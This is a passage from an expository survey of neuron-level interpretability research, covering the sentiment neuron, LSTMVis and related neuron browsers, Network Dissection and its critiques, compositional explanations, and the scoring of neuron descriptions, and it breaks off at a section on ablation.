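The cells that Karpathy and colleagues found track visible marks in the text, such as quotation marks and line breaks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that tracks a more abstract property, whether a review is positive or negative.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" trained a variant of the LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units on over 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network only had to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character, and it never received a sentiment label. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

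To see what it had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the value of every cell, again as tanh(*c*), at the end of each review. They then trained a simple classifier on these 4,096 numbers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With very few labelled examples, the classifier worked best with an L1 penalty, which pushes many of the classifier's weights to zero by penalising their total size. This suggested that only a few cells mattered, and one stood out among those that contributed most.

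On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Radford and colleagues classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly using only a threshold on this value, and 92.88% using all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains, because the other 4,095 units added only 0.58 percentage points.

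Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects what the network writes by holding the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 the reviews were positive. At −1 every review contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, including one that called the product a "great little item". They thought this might reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper presents five samples for each setting and does not measure how often the method works. The samples are still evidence that the unit influences the network's output, which Karpathy and colleagues did not have for any of their cells.

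Radford and colleagues point out that sentiment helps predict the rest of a review, which may explain why a network that only predicts characters would develop such a unit. They also suggest that the LSTM's design may encourage single-cell representations, because each gate acts on one cell at a time.

### How much depends on the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the conclusion that nearly all the information is in one unit. They confirmed that the unit exists. When they trained their own version of the network, one unit again strongly predicted sentiment, although its sign was reversed, so it was high where the original was low.

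They then trained classifiers on all the units in Radford and colleagues' network, all except the sentiment unit, or the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
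| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy on the Stanford collection rose slightly. The other units evidently contain enough information about sentiment to replace the missing one.

The last row also shows that IMDB, which Radford and colleagues used for their comparison, is the most favourable of the four datasets to the sentiment unit. The unit alone came within a point of the full set there, but was about three points behind on the other three, which consist of much shorter texts. On the Stanford collection, this gap means about 40% more mistakes than with all the units.

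The original argument is flawed because the other units could add little and still contain much of the same information. Adding a second copy of information, or removing one of two copies, barely changes a classifier's performance.

Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone. This shows that information about sentiment is spread across many units, but it doesn't show how individual units compare, since each classifier used 100 of them. When they tried every unit separately, the sentiment unit stood out from most of the others, though a few came close and many were poor predictors.

 

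These tests remove the unit from the classifier's input, not from the language model. While the network was reading a review, the sentiment unit was still active and could affect every other cell through the hidden vector, so some of the information in those cells may have come from it. To find out whether the language model depends on the unit, one would have to set it to zero during reading and measure how well the network still predicts the text.

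In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest showed the risk of reading cells only at the end of a text by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example. On the Stanford collection, accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. One added word hardly affected accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but ten added words reduced it to 50.30%. When the classifier instead used each cell's average over the whole text, one added word did not reduce accuracy on the Stanford collection.

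The experiment used all the units, so it does not measure the sentiment unit alone. But Radford and colleagues had already observed that the unit tracks sentiment as the text proceeds, and they suspected that on long documents their network gives most weight to the last few sentences. "Sentiment of the recent text" probably describes the unit more accurately than "sentiment of the review".

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in the activation space of large language models captures most of the information about sentiment across a range of tasks, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour. A direction can combine many neurons, so a network can represent sentiment as one quantity without having a sentiment neuron.

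## Searching for repeated firing patterns with LSTMVis

Karpathy and colleagues looked for readable cells by eye, one cell and one passage at a time. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) described LSTMVis, an interactive tool that starts from the text instead. The user picks a phrase, and the tool lists the neurons that stay active throughout it. It then searches a large text for other passages in which the same neurons are active together. Anything those passages have in common is a clue to what the neurons represent.

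### Drawing hundreds of neurons at once

The usual way to show a whole layer was a heatmap, with a row for each neuron, a column for each word, and colours for the activations. Strobelt and colleagues tried this first and abandoned it. A layer of several hundred neurons needs several hundred rows, and people read values less well from colour than from position. A heatmap also encourages people to look for patterns across neighbouring rows, although the order of the neurons makes no difference to the network.

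LSTMVis uses a line chart, which its developers settled on after building seven prototypes. The words run along the horizontal axis, and each neuron is a line whose height shows its activation at each word. With hundreds of lines the chart is hard to read, so users need a way to pick out the few that matter.

### From a phrase to a set of neurons

The user drags across a range of words and sets a threshold, ℓ. A neuron counts as "on" if its activation is at least ℓ at every word in the range. The user can also require the neuron to be "off" (below ℓ) at the word just before the range, the word just after it, or both. This removes neurons that were already on before the phrase or stayed on after it.

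Here are some invented activations around the phrase "a little prince":

| Neuron | Word before | "a" | "little" | "prince" | Word after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With ℓ at 0.3, neurons 2, 5, 7 and 8 are on throughout the phrase. Neuron 3 does not qualify because it drops to 0.2 at "little". If the user also requires the neurons to be off just before and after the phrase, neuron 8 is excluded because it was already on at the previous word. That leaves the set {2, 5, 7}, which Strobelt and colleagues call *S*₁. Raising ℓ to 0.6 would leave only neuron 5, so the result depends a lot on a threshold that the user sets by hand.

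Reducing each neuron to on or off makes the search simple, but it loses information. The line-length counter in the *War and Peace* model falls gradually from the start of each line to the end, and a threshold would reduce this to being on for the first part of the line. The tool also misses neurons that mark a phrase with a low value. In the network that Donnelly and Roegiest retrained, the sentiment unit was low for positive reviews, so a user who selected a positive passage would not find the unit.

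### Ranking the matches

For any other range of words, from position *a* to position *b*, the tool collects the neurons that are on throughout:

*S*₂ = {*c* : *h*ₜ,꜀ ≥ ℓ for all *a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*}

Here *h*ₜ,꜀ is the activation of neuron *c* at word *t*. If the user requires the neurons to be off before the phrase, a neuron enters *S*₂ only if its activation is also below ℓ at word *a* − 1.

The tool ranks the ranges by the size of the overlap between *S*₁ and *S*₂, that is, by how many of the selected neurons are on. If two ranges tie, the one with the smaller union comes first, because a larger union means that more unrelated neurons are on as well. The length of the range settles any remaining ties. For *S*₁ = {2, 5, 7}, three candidates would rank as follows:

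| Rank | Neurons on (*S*₂) | Size of overlap | Size of union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 5, 7} | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | {2, 5, 7, 8} | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | {2, 5} | 2 | 3 |

Since the union only breaks ties, a passage with neurons 2, 5 and 7 on along with 200 others would still rank above one with only 2 and 5 on. This matters little when the text contains many matches with few extra neurons on, because those come first. If the pattern is rare, the list could fill with passages where much of the layer happens to be on.

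The texts typically have more than a million words, so the tool first discards ranges in which too few of the selected neurons are on. It then displays the 50 best matches and shades each word by how many of the selected neurons are on at that word. Users can also load annotations, such as part-of-speech tags, which appear as coloured strips alongside the matches. If every match has the same tag, the neurons may be tracking that category.

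### Brackets, phrases and chords

The first test used an artificial language in which the right answer was known. It consists of parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that give the current depth, so a 3 can appear only inside three open parentheses. Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 neurons to predict the next symbol. Most of the lines in the chart moved at the parentheses and stayed level between them. When the researchers selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, several neurons were on at the fourth level of nesting, both there and elsewhere nearby. The network has to track the depth to predict the digits, so this mainly shows that the tool can find an expected pattern.

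The second network had two layers of 650 neurons and learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles with grammatical labels. The researchers selected "a very marked improvement" and required the neurons to switch off at the end of the phrase. The matches were all noun phrases, of various lengths and with different first words. When they selected "has invited", without requiring the neurons to switch off afterwards, the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases. The researchers never gave the network the labels and used them only to check the matches.

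They then tested this outside the tool. For every labelled phrase of more than one word, they recorded which neurons were on. They reduced these patterns to two dimensions with principal component analysis, the method Elman had used in 1991. In the plot, noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. This is better evidence than a few hand-picked selections, because it covers all the labelled multi-word phrases. But the researchers did not measure how accurately the patterns separate the two types. Noun phrases tend to contain different words from verb phrases, so a network whose neurons mostly reflected the most recent words might produce a similar plot.

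The 2017 revision of the paper added a case from genomics, in which the tool helped to debug a model.

The researchers also trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Single neurons in this model were easy to interpret. One switched on at the start of a common four-chord progression (I–V–vi–IV, familiar from "Don't Stop Believin'") and stayed on until the progression resolved, even when songs varied the pattern.

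In text, by contrast, Strobelt and colleagues found that single neurons rarely had a recognisable meaning, except for a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. Karpathy and colleagues' best-known cells follow much the same kinds of marks. Strobelt and colleagues suggest that neurons are easier to interpret in chord progressions because these have more regular long-term structure than prose. They did not count the readable neurons, so the rarity of such neurons in text is an impression, though one based on exploring many networks, including translation and summarisation systems. It suggests that the quote cell is an exception and that a property such as "noun phrase" is more likely to involve a group of neurons. If twenty neurons selected in LSTMVis together retrieve noun phrases, each may also respond to many other things.

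### What the tool cannot settle

Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can help users form a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. The 50 matches are the best of a very large number of candidates, so even if all of them are noun phrases, thousands of other noun phrases may not activate the same neurons. Top-activating images have the same weakness. Because the tool only displays activations, it also cannot show whether the network uses the pattern to predict the next word.

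LSTMVis was popular for such a specialised tool. Within about 300 days of its release, more than 95 people had copied the code to adapt it. One group applied it to a model of business processes, and another used it to study vague language in privacy policies. Later versions added a track for the network's predictions, and the same team went on to build Seq2Seq-Vis, a tool for translation systems.

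### Testing guesses and changing neurons

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepBase* that inspecting charts by hand, as LSTMVis users do, is impractical for whole networks. Their example was an LSTM with 500 neurons that completes database queries. In a chart of four of its neurons, one neuron's activation seemed to dip at spaces, but they considered this only a guess based on one short string.

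In DeepBase, the user writes such a guess as a small program that outputs a number for every character. For example, a program for finding neurons that detect the keyword SELECT outputs 1 for each letter of that word and 0 for every other character. DeepBase then scores every neuron by how closely its activations follow these numbers, using correlation or another measure. It does this up to 72 times faster than a standard implementation.

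With so many neurons tested against so many guesses about what they detect, some pairs will score well by chance, so Sellam and colleagues added a check. Suppose a neuron seems to detect conjunctions. The check replaces "and" in "He watched Rick and Morty" with "or", and separately with "chicken". If the guess is right, the neuron's activation should change more for "chicken". This test is stricter than anything in LSTMVis, but it covers only patterns that users thought to look for, while someone browsing matches in LSTMVis may notice one they did not expect.

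*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) lets users inspect and change neurons. It ranks the neurons first, so users start from a list of candidates rather than a phrase. For a chosen neuron, it shows the words that activate it most and its activations across a test text. Users can then set the neuron to zero or another value and see how this changes a translation and the system's overall score.

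### Public neuron browsers

NeuroX and DeepBase users have to supply and run a network themselves. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website launched in 2020, instead offered ready-made pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models. According to InfoQ (2020), these included synthetic images, photographs that make a neuron fire strongly, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images.

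The closest equivalent for language models is Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early transformer, and that one of its first projects was a game in which volunteers wrote explanations of neurons. In 2024 it switched its focus to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope these features are easier to interpret than neurons.

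In 2026, neurons are still a small part of the site. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million feed-forward neurons from 10 models, while the site's search covers more than 50 million features and other directions. A feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, the output words it promotes and how often it is active, and lets users try their own text. Users can also change a feature's activation and see what the model then writes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) observes that tools for safety researchers now often combine reading and editing in this way.

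*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) went back to neurons and to concepts that people define in advance. Its dashboard gives each neuron-concept pair two scores. Saliency measures how much information the neuron's activation gives about whether the concept is present. Selectivity is that concept's share of the neuron's total saliency across concepts. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for one concept and 0.1 for each of three others, its selectivity for the first is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The dashboard shuffles the labels to estimate which scores could easily arise by chance, and hides those scores.

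Knauer and colleagues tried it on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency-department records as data and diagnostic codes as concepts. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. The other neurons could still respond to something the codes do not describe.

### Searching without a user

Browsers moved to features partly because many researchers thought that neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as features from sparse autoencoders.

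Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, automated the search for groups of neurons that recur together. They ran the language model Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each prompt, score every feed-forward neuron by its influence on the predicted next word (its activation multiplied by the gradient) and keep the top five in each layer.
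2. Link two neurons if they appear together far more often than chance would predict. If each appears in 1% of the prompts, chance predicts about 1,000 joint appearances, and a link requires roughly 1,250.
3. Split the resulting network of links into tightly connected groups.
4. Test each group on new prompts. Setting its neurons to zero should change the prediction, and keeping them while setting nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to zero should preserve it.

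LSTMVis users choose a phrase and judge the matches themselves. Here nobody chooses the phrases, and the final step tests whether the model depends on the group.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities for the next word stay the same and grows as they change. The median divergence was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons. It was only 0.053 when they kept those six, along with four neurons that are influential on most kinds of text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 in those layers. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so someone testing neurons one at a time could have dismissed them all.

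The researchers put thousands of the groups in an online explorer. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group accounted for what one or more layers contributed to the prediction. When they required a group to account for at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the model may not rely on small groups of neurons, or the search may have missed them.

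## Scoring vision neurons against labelled concepts

Paying people to describe every unit, as in the 2014 study of scene networks, is too slow for networks with thousands of units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues instead calculated which label fits each unit best by comparing where the unit fires in images with where people have marked objects, materials and other concepts.

### Broden, a dataset of labelled pixels

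The calculation needs pictures in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which has six types of label.

| Type | Labels | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
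| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Pixels that software assigned to a colour |

Broden must contain at least 59,250 images, since the average colour appears in that many. The rows add up to 1,376 labels, but the paper reports 1,197, perhaps because some labels occur under more than one type.

The researchers merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

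### From activation map to label

The procedure requires no training. For each convolutional unit, it works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold *T* that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original points by interpolation.
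4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*. These pixels form the unit's mask, *M*.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels *L* that carry a given label, adding up over the dataset:

IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

6. Repeat step 5 for every label and keep the one with the highest IoU. If it exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total, the label "water" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or 0.11. If no other label scores higher, the unit is a water detector.

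The sums in step 5 include only images that have labels of the same type as the concept being scored. Some of the collections have no object labels, for example, so an unlabelled dog in one of their images would otherwise lower a dog unit's score.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects. Six units that all detect lamps add only one to this count.

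### Layers, architectures and training tasks

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase from either a person or Network Dissection described most of those regions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, broke the results down by type of concept. The table covers the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and counts the units for which raters accepted a human description.

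| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Material, part or scene | 0 | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Approval of human phrases | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of Network Dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

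Almost all the interpretable units in the first layer detect colours or textures, while more than half of those in the last layer detect objects. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, though still much worse than the human phrases. Approval in that layer was 75% for units that detect objects but only 39% for units that detect textures. Some mismatches are close, such as the automatic label "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines".

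The researchers then compared the last convolutional layers of different networks. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking partly reflects layer size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

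Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because detecting a scene's many objects helps a network recognise it.

The journal version also covers twelve networks that learned without human labels, from tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input has no colour. A network trained to write captions developed many object detectors, so networks can develop them without category labels.

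### Effects of training choices

Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Units could change what they detected during training. Two that ended up detecting cars and airplanes had both detected roads earlier.

Bau and colleagues also retrained the same network with different settings:

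- Different random starting weights led to similar numbers of detectors.
- Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, more texture detectors and fewer object detectors emerged.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.
- Tripling the last layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors with about the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

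The batch normalisation result shows that a more accurate network can have fewer readable units. However, networks with more object detectors tended to have activations that were more useful for new classification tasks. Much of this relationship comes from the gap between networks trained with and without human labels, and these networks differ in many other ways.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained an object classifier on scenes and tracked how its units changed. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. For example, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

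The labels can also help explain a wrong answer. A classifier built on ResNet's units mistook a picture of gardening for one of cutting vegetables. One of the units that contributed most to this answer had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

### Random directions and the rotation test

These counts would mean much less if random mixtures of units matched concepts just as well, as the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues suggested. To find a mixture's top images, they gave every unit in the layer a random weight and looked for the held-out images with the highest weighted sum:

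*x*′ = arg max ⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩

Here φ(*x*) is the list of the layer's activations for image *x*, and *v* is the list of weights. Inspecting a single unit is the special case where that unit has weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the digits that scored highest for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those that scored highest for a random direction in activation space shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the photographs for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units.

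Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few rows of images to judge whether a direction stood for a concept. Images that score very high in the same direction probably have similar activations, and images with similar activations often look alike, so a row of similar pictures is weak evidence that the direction stands for a concept.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim by applying a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Each new unit was a weighted mixture of all 256 old ones, so a concept coded by a single old unit became distributed across many new ones. They then ran Network Dissection on the new units. If random directions are as meaningful as single units, the number of unique detectors should stay about the same.

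Randomly rotating a layer's representation cut the number of distinct concepts its individual neurons detected by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on both a scene network and an object network, and the number fell in both.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They retrained the layers above from new random weights, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

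In the journal version, one mixture of units seemed from its top images to be a good head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single head unit. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because the top images of two detectors can look equally coherent even when one matches the concept less well overall.

The rotation test is strong evidence that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, at least in this layer. It does not show that single units are the best directions, because a carefully chosen mixture could match a concept better than any single unit. Bau and colleagues cite earlier findings that a concept often corresponds to several units together.

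The result also depends on the activation function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on newer networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they removed the ReLU from the outputs of the network's blocks and retrained it, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

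Their explanation is that ReLU acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units, or multiplying them by positive numbers, has the same effect before a ReLU as after it, but a rotation does not. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 0) into the same output, (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No operation on (1, 0) alone could produce two different results, so the network cannot compensate for the rotation later. On this account, ReLU makes training more likely to align concepts with individual units.

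### Is a score of 0.04 enough?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) judges that there is only very weak evidence that single units represent concepts. Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.04 as the threshold, and even the best unit they show has an IoU of only about 0.3. Their project website shows 30 selected units with scores from 0.058 to 0.293, about half below 0.14.

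The scores look worse than they are because IoU is a strict measure. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equally large areas, an IoU of 0.29 means 45% of each lies inside the other, and an IoU of 0.04 means less than 8% does.

The method also limits how high the scores can go. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a unit that fires only on that concept can reach only about 0.1. The 1,000-pixel mask in the water example could score at most 1,000/3,000, or 0.33.

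An IoU of 0.04 is still well above chance. In the same example, the 1,000 pixels would be the top 0.5% of 200,000. A mask of 1,000 pixels scattered at random would overlap the water by about 15 pixels and score 0.004. So a unit that just passes the threshold has a real association with its concept, but the term "detector" overstates how strong that association is.

Bau and colleagues reply that the threshold hardly matters for their conclusions, since changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. This is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects dogs.

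Freiesleben also points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, while up to 37 units match "airplane". Units that share a label are not necessarily redundant, because they can differ in ways the label doesn't capture, as the lamp units in the 2014 study do. His remaining objection is that a unit can match a concept without contributing to the network's output, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* tests this possibility.

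Zhou and colleagues list several limitations of their method. Broden has no suitable label for a unit that responds to the corner of a room. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. The method also misses concepts that several units represent together. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), an update that also covers image generators, adds that the method relies on interpretable units emerging during training.

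The choice to keep only the top 0.5% of activations is also open to criticism. When Zhou and colleagues tried other values, a stricter cut-off missed some objects, and a looser one matched more units to colours, textures and large regions. For example, two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at the strict setting were both best labelled "brown" at a loose one. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict setting because it reveals more specific concepts. But this means that "horse" describes only the unit's strongest responses, and "brown" might better predict its moderate ones.

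### Combining labels with logic

A unit may respond to something that no single Broden label describes. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the scoring to labels combined with AND, OR and NOT. One unit, for example, matches "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Extending the water example shows why this can raise the score. Suppose "river" covers another 500 pixels, 300 of them in the unit's mask. "Water OR river" then overlaps the mask by 700 pixels out of a union of 3,800, so the IoU rises from 0.11 to 0.18. If 1,500 of the water and river pixels are blue, but only 50 of those are in the mask, adding "AND NOT blue" reduces the overlap to 650 and the union to 2,350, which raises the IoU to 0.28.

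There are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas start with the ten best single labels, extend each with every possible further label, keep the ten best results and repeat. This procedure, called beam search, can miss the best formula if that formula's first few labels score poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula.

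They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels, as in Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-label formula for that unit scored 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields in general.

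Some of this improvement is automatic, because the longer formulas include the single labels as a special case. A long list of alternatives can also fit a unit that has no coherent role. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) responded to a meaningful combination and the other 40 (31%) to at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 fell into three groups:

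- For 50 units, the labels in the formula had an obvious connection, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28, the labels seemed unrelated but the pictures had something in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belonged to a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
- The other ten responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, as in the water example.

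The second group shows how hard it can be to recognise a polysemantic neuron from its labels alone. The split also depends on two researchers' judgement, the kind Network Dissection was supposed to replace.

Mu and Andreas also tested whether a network predicts more accurately when its higher-scoring units are active. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on images where a well-explained unit was active (a correlation of 0.31). In a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units in that network that simple formulas described well often reflected shortcuts. For example, one unit signalled a contradiction when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. A high score can therefore be a sign that the network has learned a crude rule.

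### Weaker activations and more labels

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% cut-off for the vision network, so their formulas describe only the strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a separate formula for each. A unit could then have one description for its highest activations and another for its moderate ones.

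*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) deals with the shortage of labels by using image-segmentation models instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. In one range of activations, the average IoU was 0.077 with human annotations and between 0.189 and 0.276 with the five open-vocabulary models tested. The higher scores do not necessarily mean better explanations, because a segmentation model can mark the wrong pixels and, since it is also a neural network, may make some of the same mistakes as the network under study.

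### Does IoU choose the right label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a neuron's description, including IoU. They illustrate the problem with six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only for the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Share of firing pictures that fit the description (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that make the neuron fire (precision) | IoU |
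|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for these scores. They took the correct label for a neuron and either removed it from half of the inputs that had it or added it to random inputs until twice as many had it. A reliable score should fall in both cases, and they required it to do so for more than 90% of neurons, across several vision and language models. IoU fell for 93.6% of neurons when they removed labels and for 99.8% when they added them. Only four other measures passed both tests. Recall did not fall for any neuron when they added labels.

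The rater study in *Network Dissection* asked people whether a phrase fit a unit's top images. This is close to measuring recall, so raters could accept "animal" for a unit that fires only for dogs. The 71% approval in the last layer may therefore include labels that are too broad. IoU is probably a better test of a label than the human check that Bau and colleagues used for validation.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation between the neuron's activations and the labels scored highest, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall.

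They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing each activation to on or off, and that no single cut-off suits every neuron. Correlation uses the full range of activations, so it would also account for the moderate responses that Network Dissection ignores. How far the ranking applies to hidden units is less certain, because a hidden unit may have no correct description, whereas an output neuron has one by design.

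## Removing neurons to test whether they matter

A unit with a high IoU for "tree" fires where there are trees, but it may barely affect the network's output. This happens, for example, when the next layer multiplies the unit's activation by weights close to zero. To find out whether a network relies on a unit, researchers remove, or ablate, it and measure how the network's performance changes.

If performance drops sharply when a unit is removed, that is good evidence that the network relied on the unit. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose two units respond to trees and each adds 2 to the score for "forest", while the next-best class scores 1.5. Removing either unit lowers the forest score from 4 to 2, which is still the highest, so the network gives the same answer. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network gets the picture wrong.

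### What to remove and what to measure

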